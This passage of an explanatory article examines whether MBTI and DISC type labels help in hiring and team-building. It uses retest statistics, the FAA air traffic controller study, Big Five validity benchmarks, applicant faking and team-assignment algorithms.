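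With a correlation of 0, the lines cross at a right angle and half of people change letter, as they would by chance, while with a correlation of 1 the lines coincide and nobody changes. At 0.86 the angle is about 31 degrees, which is 17 percent of 180, so 83 percent of people keep the same letter. The table compares the formula's results with the agreement rates that Schaubhut and colleagues report for the global sample.

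| Pair | Retest correlation | Same letter twice, by formula | Same letter twice, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E–I | 0.86 | 83% | 84% |
| S–N | 0.83 | 81% | 86% |
| T–F | 0.82 | 81% | 79% |
| J–P | 0.81 | 80% | 79% |
| All four | | 43% | just over half |

The 43 percent comes from multiplying the four rates, which assumes that a change in one letter is independent of changes in the others. When about 20 percent of people change on each letter, more than half end up with a different code. The formula also fits Form M well, where the four-week correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 imply that 66 percent of people would keep all four letters, and 65 percent did.

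On the current form the observed rate is somewhat higher than 43 percent, partly because the cut-off is not always in the middle. Of the 3,578 Americans in the national sample, 68.5 percent were S and 31.5 percent were N, so fewer people score close enough to the cut-off to change letters on a retest. Allowing for that split raises the predicted S–N agreement among Americans from 84 to 85 percent, and the observed figure was 86. In the global sample, S–N is also the pair for which observed agreement most exceeds the formula's prediction.

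The rest of the difference probably arises because letter changes tend to occur in the same people. Multiplying the four observed rates gives 45 percent, still short of half. S–N and J–P scores correlate at 0.48, so someone close to the line on one is a little more likely to be close on the other. Some people may also answer carelessly and change several letters, while careful people change none. The American retest shows no sign of such clustering, since its four rates multiply to 52 percent and 51 percent of people kept all four letters, but the sample is small.

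This problem is not unique to the MBTI. If a firm used the NEO-FFI, which has three-month correlations of 0.75 to 0.83, and labeled each person "high" or "low" on the five traits, then by the same formula only about 31 percent of people would get all five labels again. The MBTI's publisher rightly complains that nobody reports such a figure for the Big Five, but that is because researchers who use the Big Five normally keep the scores rather than convert them to labels.

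### What the cut costs

The letter is less reliable than the score. Its reliability is the correlation between the first and second sittings when the two sides of a pair are coded as 0 and 1. On an evenly split pair, an agreement rate of 80 percent gives a correlation of 0.60, because half of people would agree by chance. The four published score correlations correspond to letter reliabilities of 0.66, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60. All four are below 0.70, the level under which a test may have limited use, according to the Labor Department guide. A vendor that quotes 0.81 to 0.86 is giving the reliability of the score, which the employer's database may not contain.

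Cutting scores into two types also weakens their correlation with anything the employer wants to predict. The label records which side of the middle a person's score falls on, but not how far from the middle it is. If the two sides are coded as −1 and +1 and the split is even, the correlation between label and score equals the average distance from the middle in standard deviations, which for a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.798. For any outcome that has a straight-line relationship with the score, the label's correlation is therefore about 0.8 times the score's.

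Squaring that factor gives 0.64, so the label accounts for about a third less of the differences in the outcome than the score did. An uneven split lowers the factor further, to 0.76 with the American S–N split and to about 0.59 if a cut-off separates the top 10 percent from everybody else. Measurement error separately weakens the correlation. A trait that would correlate at 0.30 with performance if measured perfectly would correlate at about 0.27 when measured by a score with reliability 0.83, and at about 0.22 when that score is reduced to a letter.

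Clearer Thinking reports that either/or scoring significantly reduced accuracy and predictive power in its own studies, as expected mathematically. The studies used MBTI-style questions because the official questionnaire is proprietary, and the overview doesn't report the size of the effect.

### Two groups or one hump

All of these problems would be much smaller if scores formed two groups with a dip between them at the cut-off, as type theory implies, instead of a single peak with most people in the middle.

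By the mid-1980s psychologists had some evidence of such a break on some of the four scales. McCrae and Costa looked for it in the results of 267 men and 201 women aged 19 to 93 in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989). They found no support for either/or preferences or distinct types, and concluded that the questionnaire measures four fairly independent dimensions. They had created the NEO questionnaires, so they had a stake in the trait view, although they wrote that earlier research had reached the same conclusion. Pittenger (2005) made the same point, arguing that each trait roughly follows a bell curve.

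The publisher's retest figures offer another check, because the two theories predict very different results from the same correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. If everyone belonged firmly to one of two separate groups, and each sitting only added bell-curve noise around the group's center, 96 to 99 percent of people would keep each letter and about 89 percent would keep all four. If scores formed a single hump, 80 to 83 percent would keep each letter and 43 percent would keep all four. The observed rates, 79 to 86 percent per letter and just over half for all four, are much closer to the single-hump predictions. Looser groups that partly overlap would fit better than tight ones, but more overlap would also put more people near the cut-off.

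Kerwin argues that the either/or pairs are real because they correlate as expected with other questionnaires, such as the Adjective Check List and the Big Five. Those correlations show that the MBTI scales measure something, but they would look much the same whether people formed two groups or one. A 2003 analysis by Bess, Harvey and Swartz, which the publisher cites, has the same limitation. It examined managers' answers to 94 questions and found the expected four factors. This means that the questions fall into four sets, but scores on each set could still vary smoothly. Kerwin also compares the MBTI to a pregnancy test, which sorts people into two groups because there are two. But a doctor can confirm a pregnancy without the test, while no independent examination shows which side of the E–I line a person is on.

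The scoring method can't show whether people fall into two distinct groups on each pair, either. When the publisher revised the questionnaire for 2018, one of its aims was to use a statistical model consistent with type theory. It chose latent class analysis, which assumes that each pair has two hidden groups and so sorts people into two groups however the scores are spread.

### What the scales have in common with the Big Five

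The publisher's best evidence on which traits the MBTI letters may be splitting in two is a 2016 pooled analysis by Arneson, a researcher at the company. It combined seven samples, 2,243 people in all, who had taken the older Form G and a version of the NEO, a Big Five questionnaire. The third column below gives the overlap as a share, which is the square of the correlation. The last column uses the arccos formula to estimate how often someone on the matching side of an MBTI pair would also be in the upper half of the Big Five trait.

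| MBTI side and Big Five trait | Correlation | Shared variation | Upper half of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and extraversion | 0.79 | 62% | 79 in 100 |
| N and openness | 0.65 | 42% | 73 in 100 |
| J and conscientiousness | 0.53 | 28% | 68 in 100 |
| F and agreeableness | 0.42 | 18% | 64 in 100 |

The MBTI does not measure neuroticism, but neuroticism correlates modestly (0.27) with introversion. The Myers-Briggs Company attributes this mainly to an overlap between extreme introversion and poor adjustment, and to a Western bias against introverts.

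The match for extraversion is strong, so a manager who reads E as "scores high on extraversion" will usually be right. J is a less reliable sign of conscientiousness. The manager who rejected the INFP bookkeeper used J to find orderly people, but about 32 of every 100 J types would be in the lower half for conscientiousness. This mismatch also limits how well J could predict careful work, so he would do better to measure conscientiousness directly.

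The real overlap between the questionnaires is smaller than the table suggests. Arneson corrected the correlations for unreliability, which estimates what they would be if both questionnaires measured without error. Few studies reported their own reliabilities, so the correction relied on figures from the test manuals. The samples were also small, very mixed, and too few to test whether the results differ between kinds of people.

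The publisher concludes from these results that critics who say the MBTI has no validity may have to say the same of the Big Five. This is a good reply to the claim that the MBTI measures nothing. It is weaker support for the four-letter types, because the correlations are between continuous scores, which an employer loses when it stores only the letters.

### When only a weak letter changes

The Myers-Briggs Company also responds to the retest figures by saying that when one letter of a person's code changes, it is usually the letter that was least clear to begin with, and that clear preferences very rarely change. This is almost certainly right, because the bell-curve model predicts it. Under that model, with a retest correlation of 0.83, someone whose first score is at the 60th percentile has about a 65 percent chance of getting the same letter again. The chance is about 93 percent at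 the 84th percentile and over 99 percent at the 98th.

The reply works well for the publisher's purpose. In one of its studies, 1,886 people who had taken the MBTI read several type descriptions and rated how well each fitted. For all 16 types, people on average preferred the description of their own reported type. For 13 of the 16, ratings rose step by step from the opposite type to the matching one, so a description one letter off was the next best fit. People who have just answered questions about themselves will recognize a description built from those answers, so the study provides little evidence about whether types exist. It does suggest that a worker who scores near the cutoff on one pair of letters loses little by reading the neighboring description in a workshop, where he can read both and choose with a practitioner in the room.

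A filter that keeps only J applicants depends on the letter alone. At the observed J–P agreement rate of 79 percent, 21 of every 100 applicants would get the other letter if they took the test again. If applicants split roughly evenly between J and P, about ten of those the filter rejected would have passed on another day, and about ten of those it admitted would have failed.

On the same bell-curve assumptions, about 35 percent of people score so close to the middle of any one scale that they have less than a 75 percent chance of getting the same letter again. If the four scales are independent, about 82 percent of people have at least one such letter. Clear preferences are stable, as the publisher says, but few people have them on all four scales.

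Changes of more than one letter are less common. In the American retest, 11 percent of people changed two or more letters. Schaubhut, Thompson and colleagues (2018) report a British figure of 20 percent in *United Kingdom (European English) Supplement to the MBTI Manual*. Rules that name whole types, such as the Korean café's bar on ENTJs, depend on all four letters. Nearly half of all codes change on a retest, and rare codes probably change more often, because many people who get one scored close to the cutoff on at least one pair of letters.

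A person's recorded type can depend on which version of the MBTI they took, even if their answers would not change. To build the current form, the publisher gave people 230 questions that included all the items from its existing forms, so one set of answers could be scored in more than one way. In the United States, the current form and Form M gave the same four letters to 81 percent of people. In Britain they agreed for 77 percent, while the current form and the older European questionnaire agreed for only 52 percent. Changing the form could therefore alter as many British codes as retesting people several weeks later. A company that has used the MBTI in its workshops since before 2018 may hold results from more than one version, so two employees who would answer every question alike could be on file as different types.

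## Performance studies: do type labels predict how well people work?

Turning a personality score into a letter weakens it, but the weakened score could still be useful in hiring. This is largely untested for the MBTI. The Myers-Briggs Company says that there have been no meaningful studies of the question, and that established researchers in the field would not use the questionnaire to predict job performance.

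The company has also said that peer-reviewed research links type to teacher performance, among other things. It said so in a letter that Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka published with their comparison of personality tests, yet the same letter discouraged anyone from using type to predict how people will perform. Both can be true if the links are real but weak, and the nearest available evidence mostly supports that.

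### Twenty years of air traffic controllers

Between 1982 and 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, gave the MBTI to 6,420 trainees as they entered its academy. *A Longitudinal Study of Myers-Briggs Personality Types in Air Traffic Controllers* (Dollar and Schroeder, 2004) traced their careers about 20 years later. By then, 3,782 had passed the academy's screening program, 2,873 of those had become certified controllers, and 539 of the certified controllers had become supervisors or managers.

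The table gives the size of the correlation between each pair of letters and each of these steps, leaving out its direction.

| Pair | Passing the academy | Certification | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| E–I | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| S–N | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| T–F | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| J–P | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.036 |

The largest figure, 0.068, accounts for less than half of one percent of the differences in who became a supervisor. Four of the twelve are statistically significant, but in a sample this large that means only that chance alone would rarely produce them.

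J types passed the academy slightly less often than P types, at about 58 percent against 62. A manager choosing controllers by type would probably have preferred J types, because type descriptions present them as fond of schedules and routine. If the FAA had admitted only J types, its pass rate would have fallen from 59 percent to 58, and it would have turned away about 1,190 people who went on to pass. J types were also a little less likely to earn certification, but about 20 percent of certified J types became supervisors, compared with 17 percent of P types.

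Thinking types had the clearest advantage. About 20 percent of certified T types became supervisors, against 14 percent of F types. The correlation of 0.068 understates this link because promotion and the T–F label each have only two categories, which lowers the correlation. If scores and suitability for promotion both follow a bell curve, the corrected correlation is about 0.14. The same correction raises the J–P correlation for passing the academy only to about 0.06, still in favor of P.

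The study's strongest result for type was a link of 0.14 with promotion, but promotion doesn't directly measure good work. Senior staff may have preferred candidates who came across as detached and logical, or more T types may have applied. None of the three outcomes measured how well anyone handled traffic. The academy result comes closest, because it depended on the training program's standards rather than a superior's choice, and type made almost no difference to it. Dollar and Schroeder concluded that the pattern was too weak and inconsistent to help with initial screening.

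### Common in the job or better at the job

The same records show why people believe that type matters. Among male entrants, 24 percent were ISTJ and 22 percent ESTJ, compared with 19 and 13 percent of American men. Career Assessment Site's *MBTI® Test ISTJ Air Traffic Controllers* describes ISTJ as "often a good fit" for the career. That is a fair description of who goes into air traffic control, but the FAA's figures don't support it as advice on whom to hire.

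A researcher can show that a type is overrepresented in a job by comparing its share of people in the job with its share of the population, but showing that the type does the job better requires comparing success rates among people who all took up the job. Among the controllers, J types made up 70 percent of entrants, compared with 58 percent of the reference population, but they passed less often than other entrants.

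Comparisons with the population can also easily mislead when the proportions of men and women differ. Thinking (T) types were 82 percent of entrants and 53 percent of the reference sample, a gap of 29 points. But 87 percent of the entrants were men, while slightly more than half of the reference sample were women, who are less often T. The gap shrinks to 14 points among men but is 34 points among women, so the job seems to attract T types of both sexes.

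Dollar and Schroeder connect this with the psychologist Benjamin Schneider's theory that people drift toward workplaces full of people like themselves, and that those who don't fit tend to leave. On that account, some types can become overrepresented in a workforce without being any better at the work. The Myers-Briggs Company also says in its letter that many occupations attract some types disproportionately, and that this does not make those people more likely to succeed.

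Software could easily blur the distinction between how common a type is among staff and how well people of that type perform. If a model scores applicants by how closely they resemble current staff, and 70 percent of those staff are J, being J will raise an applicant's score even if J types do the work no better. To avoid this, the developer would need records of good and bad performance for people of both types.

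### Other studies and the 1991 review

Dollar and Schroeder also summarize two smaller studies of training. At the U.S. Naval Academy, Murray and Johnson (2001) found that type did not strongly predict women's academic or military success, although women who combined S, T and J were more likely to graduate. Among first-year dental students, Westerman and colleagues (1989) found only low, nonsignificant correlations between type and grades. Grades and graduation matter to employers mainly as signs of later performance, so even a strong result would not by itself have shown that type predicts how well people work.

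Studies of working adults can also fail to measure job performance. *Personality and ability predictors of the "Consequences" Test of divergent thinking* (Furnham, Crump and colleagues, 2009) used results from more than 3,000 managers who took the MBTI, a Big Five questionnaire and two ability tests at an assessment center, an event where employers test people with a series of exercises. The sample was suitable, but the outcome was a test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, and a high score on it doesn't guarantee that a manager runs a department well.

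The best-known official assessment of the MBTI is in *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of training methods that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, conducted for the Army. The chapter on career development evaluates self-assessment questionnaires that people believed would improve performance, chiefly the MBTI. The panel concluded that the test could at best capture a person's current state of mind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Use of Real-Life Situations Key to Good Training, Study Finds*. Clark (2015), a blogger hostile to the MBTI, quotes the review as finding "not sufficient, well-designed research" to justify using it in career counseling.

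The panel reported a shortage of good evidence about using the MBTI in career counseling, and it did so before the publisher released the two latest versions of the questionnaire. Its verdict therefore doesn't prove that the MBTI doesn't work, though critics often cite it as proof. The "state of mind" remark is also too harsh, since MBTI scores have proved steady over several weeks. The verdict still counts against employers who select by type, because if the research did not justify using the MBTI to advise people about their careers, it could hardly justify using it to reject applicants.

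### An MBTI-style test against the Big Five

Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka's comparison, published by Clearer Thinking, shows how much predictive power a personality test loses when its scores are converted to types. They built their own questionnaires for the Big Five, an MBTI-style test with the usual four pairs, and the Enneagram, which assigns people to one of nine numbered types. The Big Five and MBTI-style tests had 60 questions each, so neither had an advantage in length. The main analysis covered 559 paid American participants, who also answered about 40 questions about their lives, such as how much they exercised, how satisfied they were, and how many close friends they had.

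The researchers divided participants into ten groups, fitted each prediction formula on nine, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. They did this so that a scheme with more variables wouldn't win just by fitting chance patterns. They measured accuracy as R, the square root of the share of differences that the formula predicted, which can be read roughly like a correlation.

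| Information used for the prediction | Average R across outcomes |
|---|---|
| Big Five, five scores | 0.23 |
| Big Five without neuroticism, four scores | 0.18 |
| MBTI-style test, four scores | 0.15 |
| MBTI-style test, four letters | 0.11 |
| Zodiac sign | 0 |

The Enneagram's single number predicted more accurately than the four letters but much less accurately than the Big Five. Adding the MBTI-style results to the Big Five scores did not improve the predictions, so this evidence suggests that an employer who already had Big Five scores would gain nothing from the letters. The Myers-Briggs Company replies that other research contradicts this finding.

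The drop from 0.15 to 0.11 is a loss of about a quarter, close to the loss of about a fifth expected from cutting a bell curve in half. Clearer Thinking's overview had called this loss significant without giving a figure. Leaving out neuroticism also lowered the Big Five's figure from 0.23 to 0.18, which may matter for some jobs. Dollar and Schroeder noted that, of the personality measures the FAA had examined, anxiety had the closest link with success in controller training, and the MBTI has no scale for it.

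The publisher objected that the study had not used the MBTI, and that the MBTI is meant to describe people, not to predict life outcomes. The researchers answered that they had never claimed to test the official questionnaire, which is a paid product, and offered to compare the two if the company supplied it free for research. Their version was a reasonable but imperfect stand-in. Among 118 participants who remembered an earlier MBTI-style result, it matched 72 percent of the individual letters, and the whole code for 32 percent of participants.

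The gap between the MBTI-style test and the Big Five might therefore change with the official questions, but the predictive accuracy lost by using letters should not, because the loss comes from the scoring. A bigger limitation for employers is that the participants described both their personalities and their lives. Someone in a gloomy mood may report both more anxiety and less satisfaction, which strengthens the correlation. A supervisor's rating of someone's bookkeeping isn't colored by that person's mood while answering a questionnaire, so these figures are weak evidence of how well any of the tests would predict work.

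### The Big Five as a benchmark

Researchers have tested for decades how well the Big Five traits predict job performance, so the Big Five is a useful benchmark for how well type labels could predict it. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; in print 2022) provides the most cited recent estimates. It re-examined pooled studies of many selection methods, and for the Big Five it combined three large pooled analyses that covered mostly separate sets of studies.

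The last column of the table below shows how many of every 100 people hired would be above-median performers if an employer took the better-scoring half of applicants and performance followed a bell curve. Choosing at random would give 50. The figures come from the arccos formula in the measurement studies.

| Selection method | Validity coefficient | Above-median performers per 100 hired |
|---|---|---|
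| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60 |
| Assessment center | 0.29 | 59 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | 56 |
| Extraversion | 0.10 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 53 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.09 | 53 |
| Openness | 0.05 | 52 |

Structured interviews and work samples predict job performance much better than any of the Big Five personality traits. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a set standard. A work sample is a piece of the job, such as reconciling a month of accounts. Conscientiousness, the most predictive of the five traits, does about as well as an unstructured interview with a manager, and its correlation with performance is well below the 0.30 that OPM considers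 useful in most circumstances.

Personality questionnaires predict job performance better when they ask about behavior at work instead of behavior in general. For questionnaires that do this, Sackett and colleagues estimate validities of 0.25 for conscientiousness, 0.23 for emotional stability and 0.21 for extraversion. Adding "at work" to the questions roughly doubles the validity of extraversion. An MBTI result from a general questionnaire does not have this advantage.

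### The dispute over corrections

These coefficients are lower than those in older textbooks. A 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave 0.51 for both structured interviews and cognitive ability tests. The new figure for ability tests is 0.31, and the difference comes mostly from a change in statistical methods rather than new data.

Observed correlations are usually too low, partly because performance ratings contain error, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Sackett and colleagues generally assume that ratings have a reliability of 0.60, so they divide the observed correlation by √0.60, which raises it by 29 percent. Most researchers in the field accept this correction.

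The other reason is range restriction. Suppose a firm tests 200 applicants and hires the 100 with the highest scores. Only those hired get performance ratings, and their scores vary less than the full group's, with a standard deviation 60 percent as large. This lowers the correlation between scores and performance, even if the test separates good applicants from bad ones. If the correlation among those hired is small, a researcher can estimate the correlation for all applicants by multiplying it by about 1/0.60, or 1.67.

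This correction makes sense when the firm used the test in question to hire people. In many validity studies, called concurrent studies, researchers instead give a new test to current employees, whom the firm hired by some other method, and compare the scores with ratings collected at about the same time. The old hiring method narrows the range of scores on the new test only to the extent that the two are related.

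Sackett and colleagues calculated how much narrowing to expect. Different selection methods rarely correlate above 0.50 with each other, and at that level the correction is usually below 10 percent. It would reach about 30 percent if a firm had hired the top half of applicants by a method that correlated 0.80 with the new test. Earlier researchers had taken large correction factors from the few studies that reported them, nearly all of which had tested applicants, and also applied them to concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had made the same mistake in their own research and taught it to their students. In *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, Sackett called the paper the most important of his career.

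Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the case for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Critics also object that the new estimate for ability tests pools simple and complex jobs. The new figures are too low if employers often hired the people in these studies using methods similar to the test being studied, but the studies seldom report how people were hired.

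The outcome being predicted matters a lot for ability tests and very little for type labels. In a 2003 pooled analysis, Jesús Salgado used a correction factor of about 1.2 for conscientiousness. Applying it to every study would raise the coefficient from 0.19 to about 0.23. The coefficients for structured interviews and work samples would also rise, so personality's would still be lower.

### What a J would be worth

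These figures make it possible to estimate roughly what the bookkeeper's manager gains by keeping only J applicants. J–P scores correlate at 0.53 with conscientiousness, and conscientiousness predicts performance at about 0.2. If J–P is related to performance only through conscientiousness, its own validity is the product of the two:

0.53 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11

Reducing the score to a letter lowers its correlation with job performance by about a fifth, from about 0.10 to about 0.08. The Labor Department guide classifies a test with a correlation of 0.10 as unlikely to be useful.

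Suppose 100 J types and 100 P types apply, and all of them could be tried out in the job. With a validity of 0.11, the formula gives 53 or 54 above-median performers among the J types and 46 or 47 among the P types. A random choice of 100 applicants would give 50. By hiring only J types, the manager gains three or four good bookkeepers per 100 hires but rejects 46 or 47 good ones among the P types.

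In this example the letter works as well as the score, because selecting J types is the same as selecting the upper half of the scale. The score is more useful when an employer is more selective. If the firm hired only the top tenth on the J–P scale, about 57 of every 100 hires would be above the median. A manager who has only the letter cannot tell a strong J from a borderline one, so he has to choose among the J types some other way, and only 53 or 54 of every 100 hires would be above the median.

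The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Scores and performance follow bell curves, and the relationships between them are straight lines.
- J–P has no link with performance except through conscientiousness. Ferretti and colleagues found that a formula combining conscientiousness, extraversion and openness predicted their J–P scores with an R of only 0.43, so the scale also measures something else. If that remainder helps people work well, the estimate is too low, and if it hinders them, too high.
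- The 0.53 describes two questionnaires without measurement error. Real J–P scores contain some, so the true figure is probably slightly lower.
- Conscientiousness matters about as much in bookkeeping as in the average job.

The last assumption probably understates the manager's case, since bookkeeping rewards care. If conscientiousness correlated with performance at 0.3 instead, the J–P scale's correlation would be about 0.16, and 55 of every 100 J types would be above the median. The assumption about other links is harder to judge, but the controller study gives a rough check. J types did slightly worse in training for a job where order and routine plainly matter, which gives no reason to think the estimate is too low.

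The manager has better options that cost little more. He would get 56 good bookkeepers per 100 by measuring conscientiousness directly, and 64 by asking every applicant the same job-related questions and scoring the answers.

### Applicants who answer for the job

All of this assumes that applicants answer honestly, but some Chinese applicants have openly described giving the answers they think employers want. The MBTI makes this easy. On the version the FAA used, 89 of the 94 scored questions asked people to choose between two options from opposite sides of the same pair, so an applicant who knows that the firm wants J can tell that "scheduled" is a better answer than "unplanned".

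If 40 of the 100 P types among the same 200 applicants give J answers, the filter passes 140 people, about 51 or 52 percent of whom are above-median performers. Faking removes more than half of the filter's small advantage. The 60 people the filter rejects are all P types who answered truthfully, and about 28 of them would have been above the median. If every P type faked, the filter would pass everyone.

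Some of these fakers may be showing a useful skill, because working out what an employer wants can help in a job. But then the filter would be selecting for that skill, which a manager looking for orderly bookkeepers did not ask for and may not want.

Applicants can fake Big Five questionnaires too, because most people can tell that "I finish what I start" is a good answer. Many validity studies tested current employees, who had less to gain from faking than applicants do, so the 0.19 for conscientiousness may overstate how well the questionnaire predicts applicants' performance.

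Test designers try to limit faking with forced-choice questions, which make applicants choose between statements about different traits, such as "I keep careful records" and "I stay calm under pressure". When the statements sound equally good, applicants have no obvious way to look better. The MBTI's questions are also either-or, but their options are two ends of one scale. Forced choice doesn't stop a determined applicant, since anyone applying to be a bookkeeper can guess that careful records matter more.

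On a simple forced-choice test, each choice gives a point to one trait and withholds it from another, so everyone ends up with the same total. Someone strong on every trait can therefore get the same profile as someone weak on every trait. DISC questionnaires that rely on such choices have this problem. More elaborate scoring methods try to make applicants comparable. Sackett and colleagues mention that question format may change a personality test's validity, but their coefficients do not separate forced-choice tests from the rest.

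### The best case for using type

Supporters of selecting by type can fairly say that averages hide differences between jobs. Extraversion has a validity of 0.10 across all kinds of work, but it may well matter more for selling insurance than for auditing accounts. There is also good evidence that matching people to jobs can work. Sackett and colleagues estimated that the fit between a person's interests and a job's content predicts task performance with a validity of about 0.25, higher than that of any general Big Five trait. Type might provide a similar kind of match.

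A single letter could predict performance in a particular job, but somebody has to show this for that job, and it isn't enough for the letter to be common there. The controller study tested thousands of people in one job and found almost no link between type and performance. The café owners in Seoul who asked for E types could be right about busy shops, since extraversion should help in serving customers. But even if extraversion correlated with performance there at 0.25, the E–I scale would correlate with it at only about 0.20, because E–I scores correlate with extraversion at 0.79. About 56 of every 100 E types would then perform above the median, which would make E as useful as an unstructured interview. This is the most favorable realistic case for a single letter, and 44 of every 100 I types the café turned away would still have performed above the median.

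Supporters can also point out that three or four extra good workers per 100 hires may matter little to a small firm, but would mean about 340 more for a company that hires 10,000 people. This argument holds for any predictor with positive validity, and it is why employers use imperfect tests, but it only works if the alternative is hiring at random. A company of that size already interviews applicants, so the relevant gain is what the letter adds to the interviews.

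Adding the full J–P scale would improve prediction very little for a firm that already uses structured interviews with a validity of 0.42. In the best case, where J–P is unrelated to interview scores, the combined validity would rise to about 0.43 (the square root of 0.42² + 0.11²). That would produce less than one extra above-median performer per 100 hires. A conscientiousness score would add one or two on the same assumption.

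The publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, mostly offers evidence about behavior. Its *Research & White Papers* states that researchers have checked the validity of the previous two forms of the questionnaire by observing how people behave and by comparing it with related measures. Its *Applying Personality Type to Enhance Workplace Safety* (2014) cites research linking type to how people perceive risk and whether they seek or avoid it. An employer might reasonably want cautious people in a chemical plant.

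Like the Big Five correlations, these findings suggest that the letters reflect real differences between people, such as how much they talk in meetings or how many risks they take. But how a person behaves is different from how well that person works. A worker who talks more in meetings does not necessarily run better projects. The safety paper links type to attitudes toward risk, but a plant manager would still need to know whether workers of one type have fewer accidents than workers of another type doing the same job.

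## Team experiments: does assigning people by type improve results?

A type label that adds little to a hiring decision could still help a manager decide who should work together. Supporters of types argue that the right mix prevents problems such as two people who each do well alone talking over each other, or both waiting for someone else to lead. Studies of individual workers cannot test that claim, so researchers have to form teams in different ways and compare what the teams produce.

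### How a program turns labels into teams

A program that assigns people to teams starts with a target mix, such as one person of each DISC style. It gives each possible team a penalty based on how far the team is from that mix, then searches for the assignment with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose a firm wants to split eight workers into two teams of four, each with one person of each style: dominance (D), influence (I), steadiness (S) and conscientiousness (C). A team's penalty is the total number of people it has above or below one for each style. A team with two D's, no I, one S and one C has one D too many and one I too few, so its penalty is 2. If several assignments tie, the program chooses the one that divides years of experience most evenly.

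| Worker | Style | Years of experience | First run | After Karl's retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | D, then I | 8 | Team 1 | Team 1 |
| Ruth | I | 3 | Team 1 | Team 2 |
| Emil | S | 6 | Team 1 | Team 1 |
| Hugo | C | 3 | Team 1 | Team 1 |
| Omar | D | 10 | Team 2 | Team 2 |
| Nina | D | 4 | Team 2 | Team 1 |
| Faye | S | 1 | Team 2 | Team 2 |
| Gita | C | 5 | Team 2 | Team 2 |

The program can check all 35 ways to split eight people into two teams of four. No split has a penalty of 0, because the firm has three D's and one I. Twelve splits share the lowest total penalty, 2, and only one of those gives each team 20 years of experience.

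Then Karl retakes the questionnaire and comes out as I instead of D. Team 1 now has two I's and no D, Team 2 still has two D's and no I, and the total penalty rises to 4. On the second run, the program swaps Ruth and Nina, which lowers the penalty to 0. Neither has retaken the questionnaire, while Karl stays on his team. Experience is now slightly less even, at 21 years against 19, because the program gives labels priority over experience. If Karl comes out as D on a third try, the program moves Ruth and Nina back.

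A firm could prevent this by adding penalty points for each person who changes teams. The trade removes 4 penalty points and moves two people, so adding more than 2 points per person would have kept both teams as they were. But the more points the firm adds per move, the less the labels affect who works with whom.

Retesting would often change workers' labels, since only about half of people keep all four MBTI letters. If workers' results change independently, a five-person team keeps all five types only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), so a program that uses full types would almost always get different data after a retest. A rule that uses only E and I would be more stable. On the same assumption, and at the 84 percent agreement in the publisher's global sample, a team would keep all five letters about 42 percent of the time. DISC styles may change more or less often than MBTI letters.

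### Algorithms that use MBTI-like scores

Checking every way to split a class into teams soon becomes impossible, since 24 pupils can form eight teams of three in about 9 trillion ways. Andrejczuk, Roig and colleagues (2017), in *Synergistic Team Composition*, describe a program called SynTeam that starts with random teams instead. It picks two of them, tries every way of redistributing their members and keeps the best. Early on it sometimes accepts a worse arrangement, which helps it move on when no single exchange between two teams would bring an improvement.

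SynTeam uses trait scores instead of four-letter types. Pupils answer 20 questions, and the program stores a number between −1 and 1 for each of the four MBTI pairs. It gives a team more points if its members differ widely on sensing–intuition and thinking–feeling, if at least one member leans toward extraversion, thinking and judging, if at least one is an introvert, and if men and women are balanced. It combines this total with a measure of how closely the members' skills match the task. It then multiplies the teams' scores, which favors evenly matched teams. For example, two teams scoring 0.5 each give 0.25, while teams scoring 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.16.

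The personality rules come from Douglass Wilde, a Stanford professor. Andrejczuk and colleagues note that the share of Stanford teams winning national prizes from the Lincoln Foundation tripled within a decade under his method. The increase could also be due to other changes at Stanford over those years, such as in the students, projects or coaching.

The researchers also tried the program at a state school near Barcelona. It used only personality and gender to form teams of three in two classes of 24, and each team spent a week on a project. Tutors rated how well they expected each team to do. The researchers then measured how far several predicted rankings were from the ranking by actual marks, with 0 meaning a perfect match. A random ranking scored 0.42, the tutors 0.28 and the program's best formula 0.15. That formula gave 80 percent of the weight to competence and 20 percent to personality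 and gender. The program ranked the teams more accurately than the tutors only when competence had more than 20 percent of the weight.

This is weak support for composing teams by personality. The researchers found the best weighting after they had the results, and they calculated competence from the pupils' school marks, which would be expected to predict their project marks. More importantly, the program formed all the teams, so the trial tested whether a formula could predict which teams would do well, but not whether teachers' own groupings would have done worse.

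In a second paper, *Synergistic Team Composition*, Andrejczuk, Bistaffa and colleagues (2019) improved the search. On large problems, their shortcut reached at least 75 to 95 percent of the best possible score, depending on the problem. These percentages measure how well the program maximizes its formula, but a team with a high score may still work badly if the formula rewards the wrong things. Andrejczuk and colleagues also note that Farhangian and colleagues had earlier composed teams from classical MBTI types and estimated the teams' chance of success with a statistical model, without checking how real teams performed.

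### Balanced teams against leader-heavy teams

The strongest experimental support for mixing types comes from an online study that used DISC. In *Personality matters*, Lykourentzou, Antoniou and colleagues (2016) formed 14 teams of five. Some teams had a balanced mix of styles, and others had too many leader types (D's and I's in DISC). The balanced teams did significantly better on a collaborative task and had less conflict. Their members were more satisfied and felt more accepted.

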